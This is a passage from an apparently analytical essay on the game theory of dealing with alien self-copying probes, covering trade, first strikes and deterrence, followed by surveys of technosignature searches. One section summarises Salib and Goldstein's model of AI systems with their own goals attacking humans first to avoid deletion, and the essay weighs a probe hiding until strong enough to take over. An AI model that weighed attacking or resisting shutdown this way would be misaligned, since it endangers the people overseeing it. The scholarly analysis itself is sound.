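| Humans cheat | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single sale, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Now let $w$ be the chance that there will be another sale after this one. Someone who always delivers to a tit-for-tat player scores 3 every time. The most tempting alternative is to cheat every other time, which scores 5, then 0, then 5 again. Honesty pays better when

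$$\frac{3}{1-w} > \frac{5}{1-w^2}, \quad \text{or} \quad w > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

That requirement is modest, because at $w = 2/3$ the parties expect only three sales in all. A probe that settles in the Solar System would easily meet it. One that only stops for fuel might not, because both sides would know which delivery was the last.

Inequality is a harder problem than a short stay, because tit-for-tat protects a party only if the other would be worse off without its cooperation. Suppose the visitor doesn't need us and scores 3 even when both sides cheat, the same as when both cooperate. It then loses nothing if we refuse to deal with it, and it always does better by cheating.

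The buried gift fails the remaining test, that the parties expect to meet again. The probe may be long gone by the time the recipients evolve, and then they couldn't return the favour. A giver that valued each year 0.001% less than the one before would value a benefit a million years away at about 1/22,000 of the same benefit today. Ellery answers that there is little evidence that people discount the future at any stable rate. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a machine would care about a species that doesn't exist yet. Leaving a gift might use very little of a probe's resources, so a generous probe could well do it out of kindness or good manners, but the theory of trade gives no reason to expect it.

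A careful probe has the most reason to withhold the most valuable technologies it could trade to humans. A universal constructor could multiply without limit, and an interstellar engine would let humans compete for other stars.

### What humanity could offer

Much of what people might sell is information, such as science or music, which a visitor could copy. Once it had a copy, it would have no reason to pay again.

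| Humanity's offer | What the visitor could get without us | What it would still need us for |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific information | Anything we broadcast or put online, most of which it may already know | Unpublished results |
| Culture | Copies of existing works | New works, and explanations of old ones |
| Local knowledge | Its own surveys of ores, orbits and living things | Past observations that exist only in private archives |
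| Industrial help | The same goods from its own factories, later | Goods before those factories exist |
| Consent | Nothing | All of it |
| A good reputation | Whatever other observers saw for themselves | Our testimony |

Culture seems to be humanity's best long-term export, because a visitor that valued new human art would need living humans to keep making it. However, the visitor might not need all eight billion people, and it might not need the people it kept to be free.

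Industrial help could be worth a lot to a probe that grows slowly. The seed that Freitas designed takes 500 years to become a factory of 350,000 tonnes, and American steelworks produce that weight of steel in two days. The steel would still have to be taken to a moon of Jupiter and made into a factory, but even partial help might save the probe centuries. Our help would be worth much less to a machine like Ellery's lunar module, which triples its numbers every six months and could reach the same weight by itself in under five years. Working with us also has drawbacks. Another commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares hiring humans to letting a toddler cook dinner. Checking our work might take the machine more time than our help saved.

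A visitor can't take consent by force, because agreement given under threat isn't consent. But it would offer something in exchange for consent only if it cared about having permission, or if people could make trouble for it when it acted without permission. Freitas thought people would try to, even against a probe that took almost nothing. How much bargaining power that threat gives them depends on who would win a fight.

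A good reputation matters if anyone else is listening. A radio report of bad treatment would reach a star 10 light-years away 990 years before a probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Such reports could be a serious deterrent in the peaceful network that Borisenko imagines, but nobody knows of any listeners. Listeners would also have trouble telling a false accusation from a true one, and a probe strong enough to wrong us might be able to stop us from reporting it.

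### Promises and rights

Each side of a deal needs a reason to keep its word. The weaker side can remove the temptation to steal by keeping little worth stealing. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models humans who mine zinc that a superintelligence wants. The machine always steals zinc that they stockpile to sell, but stealing isn't worth the effort if they mine only enough to live on. A machine patient enough to wait for later deliveries then pays in advance. This could work for labour, new research or ore still in the ground, if the probe needed people to mine it. It doesn't help with land or sunlight, which people don't produce and so can't withhold by not working.

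Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, want to use the law to prevent conflict between people and the AI systems they build. Under present law, such a system owns nothing and its owner may delete it, so an AI with its own goals would have strong reason to attack first, and so would humans. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000, and the opponent gets nothing. Each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other chooses.

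An agreement not to attack wouldn't prevent conflict, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. A right not to be switched off would also be unreliable, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it one day. Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals, such as a vaccine in return for computer time, each small enough for a court to enforce. If each side gets a payoff of 3 from every deal, then after 1,667 deals each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

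That result depends heavily on the model's assumption that conquest brings a one-time gain. If the winner could use the captured resources to earn 3 or more per round, trade would never catch up. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but if a machine values each round more than 0.06% less than the one before, the total from trade never reaches 5,000. The pace of trade therefore makes a great difference. At one deal a day, 1,667 deals take four and a half years, but they would take 333,000 years if each one required an exchange of messages with makers 100 light-years away.

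Each side must also trust the other enough to begin. Let $V$ be the total value of trading peacefully and $p$ the chance that the other side will do so. Peace is the better bet when

$$pV > 5{,}000p + 1{,}000(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1{,}000}{V - 4{,}000}.$$

If both sides expect 1,667 deals, trade is only just better than attack, so each would have to be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. If they expect 2,000 deals, a 50% chance is enough, and if they expect 10,000, a 4% chance is enough. The more deals both sides expect, the less they need to trust each other. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by showing that humans intend to trade.

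There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. They also cite an experiment in which giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. All of this evidence is about relations between humans, who can usually hurt each other and can seldom do without each other permanently.

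Legal rights would do less for an alien visitor than for an AI made on Earth. Granting a probe title to a mine on the Moon would restrain people who wanted to attack the probe, which gives it a reason to trust us. But a court could hold the probe to its side of the bargain only if it could seize something the probe valued. It also isn't clear who could sell the Moon or the asteroids, since the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming them. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also suits self-copying machines badly. They would not give AIs a right to reproduce, because a population that could copy itself freely might soon become strong enough to stop needing the bargain. They accept that no rights would restrain a machine that could win a conflict without losses and had no use for human work.

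### When a partnership would last

Without a court, the parties could still trade in instalments. Suppose that a visitor buys ore in 100 equal lots and makes a 10% profit on each. If it takes the first lot without paying, it gains the price of one lot but loses the profit on the other 99, which is nearly ten times as much. Once fewer than ten lots remain, cheating is more profitable than paying. If people can foresee that, they will stop delivering before then. The visitor will expect them to stop, which gives it a reason to cheat earlier, and the same reasoning can repeat back to the first lot, so that no trade takes place. An open-ended agreement avoids this because neither side knows which lot will be the last.

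A partnership would therefore be stable if people kept producing something the probe wanted and could not copy or make with fewer resources, if people did not live on the resource the probe lacked most, and if each side could monitor the other and harm it by ending the partnership. These conditions also apply with the roles reversed, because people might be tempted to cheat a newly arrived probe that was short of fuel.

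These conditions are easiest to meet soon after the visitor arrives. It has few factories, so our help is worth the most, and it can mine an empty asteroid without a fight, so it gains almost nothing by taking what we use. If its industry keeps growing, it needs less from us every year, and once it has filled the empty places, our land and sunlight become worth taking. We would then have the least power to enforce an earlier promise to stop growing. In return for early help, it might therefore be best to ask for a limit on growth, built into the visitor's machines while it still needs us, rather than an engine or a universal constructor.

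## Fear, first strikes and deterrence

A bargain with a newly arrived probe can last only if neither side attacks first, and either might attack even if there were enough ore and sunlight for both. In Freitas's story, people try to destroy a probe that takes almost nothing from them. They may fear what it could do later, and a probe that understood this would have reason to fear them.

### The dark forest

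The best-known argument that fear alone leads to war takes its name from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. The novel compares the universe to a forest full of armed hunters who keep silent and shoot anyone they find. The argument has five premises:

1. Every civilization puts its own survival first.
2. Civilizations keep expanding, but the amount of matter stays the same.
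3. No civilization can be sure of another's intentions, or of what the other believes about its own.
4. Technology can advance so fast that a harmless neighbour may soon become a deadly one.
5. A civilization can destroy a distant neighbour cheaply and without giving itself away.

If all five hold, the safest policy is to destroy any civilization you find and hide from the rest. Liu's characters spell out the first four. The fifth matters just as much, because a civilization whose attack failed or revealed its location might have done better to stay quiet.

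The premise about matter adds little to the argument, because a civilization with plenty of resources could still strike out of fear of what its neighbour might become. The premise about technology applies well to self-copying machines, because they could far outgrow a neighbour before it saw any change.

Fast ships would make the fear worse. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes ships travelling so close to the speed of light that any signal from them would arrive only 0.15 seconds before they did. It argues that a civilization exposed to such arrivals would have a strong motive to hide or to strike first. The light from a slow probe's launch would reach us centuries before the probe did, which would give far more warning if someone were looking for it.

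The reasoning resembles a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which, as in a single sale without a contract, the hostile move scores higher whatever the other side does. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if destroying a peaceful neighbour is better than living beside it. For a civilization that just wants to survive, that isn't obvious, because a strike takes effort and might fail. Suppose its scores are these:

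| | Neighbour waits | Neighbour strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 4 | 0 |
| It strikes | 3 | 2 |

If it knew that its neighbour would wait, it would wait too. Let $q$ be the chance that the neighbour strikes. Striking is then the better choice when

$$3(1-q) + 2q > 4(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides prefer peace, but a one-in-three suspicion is enough to start a war. In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) warn of a similar "Hobbesian trap" at first contact, when humans and aliens might be unable to translate each other's messages. They borrow a two-player model of the Cold War in which attacking is the less risky choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. They say it might be premature to conclude that humans should strike first.

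Talking helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon writes that two sides who both prefer peace should easily be able to agree on it. Agreement is hard when a reply takes two centuries, but a probe in the Solar System could answer within hours. Fearon illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can believe the other's promise of peace, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

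### Deadly probes and silent survivors

In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), the scientist and novelist David Brin considered the possibility that one civilization in 10,000 was paranoid or xenophobic and sent out self-copying "deadly probes" that destroyed other civilizations soon after those civilizations discovered radio. Even if life arose often and starflight were easy, hardly any civilization would then last long enough for others to hear it. In *Xenology*, Brin adds that a civilization might release such machines by accident, like the Berserkers in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction.

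If each of 10,000 civilizations had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending deadly probes, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had done so. The probes would then have to keep their purpose through a very large number of copies, and drift could make them harmless, just as it could make harmless probes deadly.

Korhonen also argues that an ancient and hostile civilization would have had time to put sentinels in most star systems, and that waiting until their victims had technology would be a poor plan. Sentinels that waited for radio would also need to be close by to strike soon. If one at Proxima had picked up a television programme from 1951 and set out immediately at 1% of light speed, it would arrive around 2380. Our survival so far is some evidence against a hostile sentinel inside the Solar System, but hardly any against a slow one at another star.

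Adrian Kent suggests that signals from other species could become rare without anyone intending that outcome. He supposes that life has arisen often, that species from different planets meet fairly often, and that these meetings often leave one of them extinct or in hiding. The survivors would then mostly be species that are hard to notice. Kent argues that inhabited planets are so far apart that a predator would struggle to find one unless its inhabitants revealed it. Some survivors would be hiding on purpose, while others would have no interest in sending signals or would look so strange that nobody recognized them as alive.

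A serious problem with Kent's idea, as he points out, is that a predator exposes itself by attacking. When a noisy planet goes quiet, observers may guess that somebody has taken it over and start searching the neighbourhood. The predator could leave the planet's transmitters running, but then conspicuous planets would be as common as before. It could make its victims appear to have destroyed themselves, though nobody would believe this after several cases close together. If fear of exposure deters every predator, noisy species survive. Kent answers that species would differ in caution, so predation would make conspicuous ones much rarer without eliminating them. He admits that this may not be the most likely outcome.

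He also thinks a species in hiding might destroy a noisy neighbour before it attracted predators to the area. He doubts this would necessarily add to the danger, but his own point about planets that go quiet suggests it could.

The same selection would act on probes. A machine that strips an asteroid belt gives off a lot of heat, while one that lies dormant in a distant orbit is very hard to find. If Kent is right, the probes that last longest should be small, quiet and use few resources. But such a probe might well see humanity as a threat, because our activity could draw attention to the region where it is hiding.

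### What an attacker would have to get right

Korhonen accepts that civilizations may be unable to prove that they are peaceful, but argues that a first strike would still be too risky. He uses an example from the Cold War. In 1954 a study group of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. The reasoning was much like the dark forest argument, in that even a 1% chance of war each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century, and a later war would be more destructive. Moral and political objections counted against the plan, as did the near certainty that some Soviet warheads would get through.

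An interstellar attacker would have to identify every essential target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and have no third party willing and able to punish it. Korhonen puts the chance of punishment at

$$P_{\text{punished}} = 1 - \left(P_{\text{identified}} \times P_{\text{hit}} \times P_{\text{destroyed}} \times P_{\text{no third party}}\right).$$

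If the attacker is 95% sure of each of the four factors, the chance of punishment is $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 18.5%. At 90%, the chance is about 34%. To get it below 1%, the attacker would have to be about 99.75% sure of each factor.

A retaliatory strike by a one-tonne object could carry the energy of 0.107 gigatons of TNT at a tenth of light speed, 3.3 gigatons at half light speed and 131 gigatons at 99% of light speed. The last figure is about 20 times Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. He estimates from studies of nuclear strategy that threatening between 1% and 10% of everything an attacker has may be enough to deter it.

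Distance makes good intelligence about another civilization very hard to get. If a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker's information would be 200 years old when its fleet set out, and the fleet would need another 200 years to arrive at nearly the speed of light. With 100,000 civilizations, the total lag would be almost 900 years. By then the targets might have acquired colonies or weapons. They might also have been stronger than they looked all along. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century raider who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and concludes that the locals have nothing better. An advanced civilization might even build a primitive-looking decoy to lure aggressors into the open.

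Survivors of a first strike would also be a danger to the attacker. Korhonen says that 5,000 survivors, growing at 1% a year, could become seven billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, but either period is short for an attacker seeking permanent safety.

Korhonen's formula treats the four factors as independent, and they may not be. Good intelligence makes it easier both to find targets and to hit them, and an intelligence failure could cause all four factors to fail together. If the attacker is 95% sure of each factor, the chance of punishment could be from 5%, if all the failures happen together, to 20%, if no two ever do. At 90%, the range is 10% to 40%. Korhonen's figures are therefore near the top of these ranges.

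The formula also leaves out the danger of doing nothing. A civilization that saw a 50% chance that its neighbour would one day destroy it might prefer an 18.5% chance of being punished for striking. Deterrence works best against attackers that are only slightly afraid or that plan to strike repeatedly. The dark forest requires a civilization to strike every other civilization it finds, and after ten strikes at 18.5% each, the chance of being punished at least once is 87%.

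Third parties are especially hard to account for because nobody can count neighbours they haven't detected. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen treatments of first strikes and found that ten assume a known set of players. Dam's own model allows for unknown ones. In one example, a civilization faces a neighbour that will certainly keep attacking it. Over three periods, it can expect to survive for 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But striking is certain to be the better choice only if the chance that an unseen party intervenes is at most 44.5%. If the civilization considers 200 further periods instead of two, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, the right choice depends on what the unseen party would do, since it might punish a striker or help a civilization that held back. The same difficulty affects arguments for restraint, and Dam recommends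 neither course.

Jebari and Asker (2024) are more hopeful in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. Finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many others we haven't seen, and that something prevents them from attacking. This argument is weaker if we find a probe, because a self-copying probe could have come from thousands of light-years away and would be weak evidence of how many civilizations are nearby.

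### When the probe is already here

Korhonen's argument is much less reassuring if the probe is already in the Solar System. It could watch our cities and bases from close by, without the lag of centuries. Humans couldn't retaliate against its makers, who might be unknown, out of reach or extinct. The table uses guessed probabilities to apply his formula to a distant attacker, a probe in the Solar System that attacks us, and humans who attack the probe.

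| Attacker's confidence | Distant civilization attacks us | Local probe attacks us | We attack local probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies every target | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| Hits them all | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Ends retaliation for good | 95% | 99% | 80% |
| No third party | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| **Chance of punishment** | **18.5%** | **7.8%** | **55%** |

Most of the local probe's remaining risk comes from third parties. If it thinks nobody else is watching, its estimated chance of punishment falls to 3%. Humans could still threaten its local factories, which would deter a probe that needed them to finish its mission.

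Korhonen assumes that a civilization with no retaliation to fear has little need to attack, because destroying someone who can never hurt it wouldn't make it safer. On this view, retaliation deters any attacker that is vulnerable to it, and an invulnerable one has no motive. This reasoning covers only attacks made out of fear. A machine that wanted Earth's sunlight and gave humans no weight could have a motive to attack without fearing them, and Korhonen himself sets aside attacks from ideology, carelessness or accident.

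The assumption also depends on what humans might become. We can't threaten a distant star today, but we might in a few centuries. Korhonen compares a hostile civilization's position now with that of the United States between 1945 and the first Soviet bomb, when the United States could have struck without fear of nuclear retaliation. He thinks most distant attackers would miss this opportunity, since they would need forces within about 100 light-years to reach us this century. A probe in the Solar System could attack at any time.

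If humans attacked first, their biggest worry would be the probes that survived. Factories that multiply as fast as Ellery's could recover within years, so missing a single copy could undo the attack. Bracewell's probe, which doesn't copy itself, would be much easier to destroy, but humans would also have much less reason to destroy it.

Probes launched from Earth could cause the same fear elsewhere. Korhonen imagines a human craft flying through a system that looks empty and accidentally damaging a civilization that had chosen to stay quiet, which mistakes the damage for an attack and strikes back. He wants mission planners to establish beyond reasonable doubt that a target system has no intelligent life, or that the mission won't even appear dangerous to any life there. A hidden civilization is hard to rule out, so sending slower craft on courses well away from any planet would be a sensible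 precaution.

### Why a costly war can still happen

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split between $31 and $69. More generally, if side A would win with probability $p$ and the costs of war are $c_A$ and $c_B$, as fractions of what is at stake, both sides prefer peace whenever A's share is between

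$$p - c_A \quad \text{and} \quad p + c_B.$$

Higher costs widen this range. What needs explaining is why two rational sides would ever miss it.

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If both are sure of victory, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and $100 can't satisfy them both. They could avoid this by showing each other their forces, but each gains from bluffing, and honesty can be dangerous. Before their war of 1904, Japan couldn't persuade Russia of its strength, because Russia had no reason to believe what it was told, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. A probe would have the same problem, because revealing where all its copies were would give humans a list of targets.

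Better information can also make war more likely, though. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Similarly, humans would probably be more willing to fight a probe if they learned that it meant to fill the whole Solar System with factories.

The parties may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain that both prefer to war. In Fearon's example, whoever attacks first has an 80% chance of winning, which makes a surprise attack worth $60 to either side. Each side therefore needs at least $60 to accept peace. Together they need $120, which is more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that the advantage of surprise is often this large. He finds that even in July 1914, European leaders didn't think they had to attack regardless of the peace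 terms. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of safe bargains and makes other problems worse.

Some stakes also seem impossible to divide. Two princes can't both be king of Spain, and a probe and a human mining company might both want the whole of the best thorium deposit. But rivals could take turns, pay compensation or draw lots. Powell argues that even when the stakes really are indivisible, there are agreements both sides prefer to war. A lottery with the same odds as the war, for example, would spare both sides the damage of fighting. The loser might fight anyway, though, so the problem is again how to make both sides keep their promises.

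None of this predicts any particular war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a single war happened to explaining why a coin landed heads.

### A probe that is weak now and strong later

A promise is especially hard to believe when the side making it is about to become much stronger. Suppose a probe has just arrived and begun to build. If humans fight it this decade, the probe has a 20% chance of winning. By next decade, it will have enough factories to raise that chance permanently to 80%.

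Let the disputed resources be worth one unit per decade, and let each decade count for 10% less than the one before, so that the whole future is worth 10 units. War costs humans one unit. If they strike now, they can expect

$$0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7 \text{ units}.$$

If they wait, the probe will be able to dictate terms next decade. A war at that point would be worth only $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ unit to humans, so the probe could offer them a tenth of the resources and they would accept. Even if it took nothing at all during the first decade, they could expect only

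$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9 \text{ units}.$$

They therefore do much better by striking. In Fearon's general version, the declining side attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, $\delta$ is how much the next period counts compared with this one, and $c_B$ is the declining side's cost of war. Here the left side is $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.52$ and the right side is only 0.01.

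The war would be a waste for both sides. If the probe took a quarter of the resources forever, humans would get 7.5 units and the probe 2.5, whereas the probe would get about one unit if it fought now with the same losses. But next decade the probe could demand nine-tenths, and nobody could hold it to a quarter. Humans needn't think the probe is hostile or plans to attack them to start the war, because, as Fearon explains, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, though Fearon thinks this motive usually works together with other causes.

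Making the war more damaging for humans would hardly help. If they lost two units in it instead of one, striking would still be worth six, while waiting would be worth only one, because they would be even less able to resist the probe's demands later. Trust would help, but humans should accept the deal only if they were at least 91% sure that the probe would keep to a quarter forever rather than break the deal next decade. Loeb's plan to study a visitor's responses would have to produce very strong evidence to make them that sure.

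Slower growth would help much more. If war caused the same losses, humans would have no reason to strike as long as the probe's chance of winning rose only from 20% to 23% in the first decade, then to 27%, and so on. That chance could pass 80% after eleven decades without giving humans a motive to strike, provided that the probe took none of the disputed resources in the meantime. Humans would still end up with a small share, so the outcome would be peaceful but unfair. A permanent limit on growth would make it both peaceful and fair.

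Fearon observes that a rising power can have good reason to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, and that European states sometimes compensated one another in this way. A probe could let humans inspect its factories, build them where humans could disable them, or share enough technology for human defences to keep pace. Inspection would fail if the probe had hidden a copy. Gains from trade could also make waiting more attractive, but only if they continued after the probe stopped needing human help.

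Humans could reduce the danger by making themselves harder to destroy, for example by settling far from Earth. A secure ability to retaliate would keep their bargaining power from collapsing as the probe grew, and would give them less reason to strike while they still could.

An old probe that never copies itself might instead fear humans. It would see our industry growing around it and might want to strike before we became too strong. Human industry has grown slowly compared with self-copying factories, which weakens this motive, but humans may soon build such factories themselves.

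Powell describes another reason to fight, which doesn't require a sudden change in strength. A side that has to maintain a permanent guard against attack may decide it would lose less by removing the threat for good. In this example, though, humans would lose much less by using 5% of the resources on a guard every decade than by fighting a war with a 20% chance of losing everything.

A probe that understood this would have a strong reason to stay hidden until it could no longer lose. Humans would then probably find it late, with its factories already running, and they couldn't tell whether it had been hiding out of caution or preparing to take over. If it wanted a partnership, it would do better to announce itself on arrival, while humans could still check that its limits were real, although that is also when they could most easily destroy it.

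## What the absence of visible probes shows

The Solar System would look as it does now if a probe were staying hidden until it was strong, or if the Galaxy had no probes. The astrophysicist Michael Hart, and later Frank Tipler, preferred the second explanation.

### The argument from an empty Solar System

Hart began his 1975 argument by observing that there are no beings from other stars on Earth. At a tenth of the speed of light, a wave of ships that never paused would cross the Galaxy in about 650,000 years, less than 0.01% of the Galaxy's age. Hart reasoned that if anyone had set out even a few million years ago, they would be here by now. Tipler strengthened the argument by proposing self-copying probes, which would make such a wave cheap to start.

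The argument is valid. If an old civilization would certainly have sent probes here, and there are no probes here, then there was no old civilization. But both premises are open to doubt. Civilizations may have had reasons not to send probes, and Hart's observation covers only Earth, whereas Tipler's conclusion depends on the whole Solar System being empty, and nobody has checked most of it. Searches can make some kinds of probe less likely, and so far they have done this much better for probes that use a lot of energy than for probes that use little.

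### Waste heat from other galaxies

Nearly all the energy machines use eventually leaves them as heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014) uses this to extend Hart's argument beyond the Milky Way. If spacefaring life quickly fills its galaxy and its energy use keeps growing, then the heat from old civilizations in other galaxies should be detectable in the mid-infrared. The project, called G-HAT, surveyed about 100,000 galaxies using images from WISE, a NASA infrared space telescope.

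*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) found no galaxy that turns more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies were bright enough in the infrared that they could be turning more than 50% of it into waste heat. If natural causes, such as dust warmed by young stars, explain all fifty, the limit will fall to 50%.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set much tighter limits for 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all of each galaxy's infrared brightness, plus a margin for error, as waste heat from machines. Even then, machines in the typical galaxy could be using power equal to no more than about 2 or 3% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. They conclude with 95% confidence that at most one nearby galaxy in 6,200 has machinery at around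 room temperature that gives off heat equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

That last figure has a weakness. The analysis left out about one in eight galaxies in the starting catalogue, some because of poor data and others because their colours suggested a burst of star formation or a feeding black hole. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a galaxy full of machines could have the same colours. They found that the limit hardly changes if they keep those galaxies in, but the calculation still assumes no detections, so it treats the brightest ones as natural.

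We can learn almost nothing from these surveys about civilizations with modest power use. Suppose each of the 100 billion stars in a galaxy had a civilization that used as much power as humanity does. Together they would give off $2 \times 10^{24}$ W, or 0.5% of the Sun's output. Huang and colleagues' typical limit is at least 500 million times the Sun's output.

### Candidates for Dyson swarms

A Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around a star that captures much of its light and re-emits it as heat. Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers in Sweden, examined about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. In 2024 it picked out seven red dwarfs that looked too bright in the infrared, and it later added three more. The original seven seemed to release 7% to 17% of their energy as heat, about what a partial swarm would produce. Young stars often have warm dust around them that could also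 explain the heat, but *Project Hephaistos* (2026), the project's third paper, found no signs of youth in the stars whose spectra it examined.

WISE's infrared images blend together everything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can make the star appear to give off extra heat. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked whether the heat came from the stars' positions. They found strong evidence of background objects for candidates B and C, weaker evidence for A, H and J, and no obvious contamination for D, E, F and I. Radio images had already shown a distant galaxy beside G.

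Then Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, the fourth paper in the series, observed D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star, and those galaxies account for the extra heat. Two of the four candidates that had looked uncontaminated have now been ruled out, which makes the other two, F and I, less promising.

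Coincidences like these are plausible in a sample of so many stars. Circles 5 arcseconds in radius around each of five million stars would cover about 30 square degrees of sky. Seven chance alignments would therefore need only one suitable galaxy for every four square degrees, an area about 20 times that of the full Moon.

Even if all ten candidates turn out to be natural, smaller swarms could still exist. Natural dust also produces extra infrared light, so the project's limits are weak except for swarms that cover most of a star.

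### The Moon, Mars and nearby orbits

If a probe uses little energy, we could find it only if it were nearby. According to *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011), such probes would probably be 1 to 10 metres across, and we may be able to rule them out only on Earth's surface. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls the completeness of searches in the Solar System "extremely low".

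Nobody has found an alien artifact, or even a candidate, in close-up orbital images of the Moon and Mars, according to *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026). But people have looked closely at only a small part of these images. The Moon is the best-photographed place beyond Earth. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken more than two million close-up images of it. In the sharpest, each pixel is half a metre wide, so a 10-metre object would be about 20 pixels across. For Mars, there are more than 92,000 images with pixels as small as 30 cm, but they cover only a few per cent of the planet.

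Software may be able to examine the rest. *A Machine Learning Based Search for Lunar Anomalies* (Kelahan, Angerhausen and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 52 million patches of the Moon's surface, each 32 metres square, to learn what ordinary lunar ground looks like. The network reconstructs each patch, and patches it reconstructs poorly get higher anomaly scores. It gave high scores to most patches containing known landers and crash sites, including Apollo 11 and China's Chang'e 6. It also flagged two rocks that enthusiasts had considered suspicious.

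A search of the whole Moon is still to come and will be laborious. The training patches cover about 0.14% of the surface. The whole surface would make 37 billion patches, so even if the software flagged only one in a million, people would have to check 37,000. In tests, the software's ranking of patches was about three times as precise as chance, which is useful but would leave many false alarms. The software is also biased towards things that fill a patch, and a 10-metre object would fill only a tenth of one.

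Searches of nearby orbits are even less complete. Astronomers have partly searched the Lagrange points, where an object can keep pace with Earth or the Moon using little fuel, and found nothing. *A glint in the eye* (2021) notes that probes could also hide among the small asteroids that share Earth's orbit. It proposes looking for glints on photographic plates taken before 1957, when no human satellites could have caused them.

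By a rough calculation, a 10-metre object could go undetected almost anywhere inside Neptune's orbit at any given moment. The brightness of reflected sunlight falls with the square of the object's distance from the Sun, and again with the square of its distance from Earth. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile can detect objects down to about magnitude 24.5 in a single exposure. If a 10-metre object reflects a tenth of the light that hits it, Rubin could see it only within about 24 million km of Earth, a sixth of the distance to the Sun. In the asteroid belt, the object would be about 400 times too faint. A sphere of that radius makes up one part in 6 million of the volume inside Neptune's orbit.

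A working probe would be easier to find than a dormant one. If Hein's 100-megawatt computer ran on a reactor in the asteroid belt, it would give off at least as much heat as a dark asteroid 760 metres across but reflect much less sunlight, a mismatch that would be worth investigating.

### The case of 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known object to enter the Solar System from interstellar space. Later that month, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, considered whether it was a spacecraft, possibly a hostile one, as the dark forest argument would suggest. They called the paper largely a teaching exercise and said that a natural object, probably a comet, was by far the most likely explanation.

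Their case rested mainly on coincidences. The object's path lay within 5° of the plane of Earth's orbit, which they gave a 0.2% chance. It would pass behind the Sun as seen from Earth just when a braking manoeuvre would work best. It would also come fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. They put the chances of these approaches at 5.5%, 4.0% and 2.2%, and multiplied them to get about 0.005% for all three.

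That last figure greatly overstates the coincidence. A run of results such as 1%, 10% and 5% would have given the same product and seemed just as remarkable. For three independent chances, the probability of getting a product as small as $p$ is

$$p\left[1 + \ln\frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{p}\right)^2\right],$$

which is about 0.3% here, or 60 times their figure. They also chose the three planets after seeing the path. There are 56 ways to choose three planets from eight, so if any of them would have impressed the authors as much, the chance of finding at least one could be as high as 16%.

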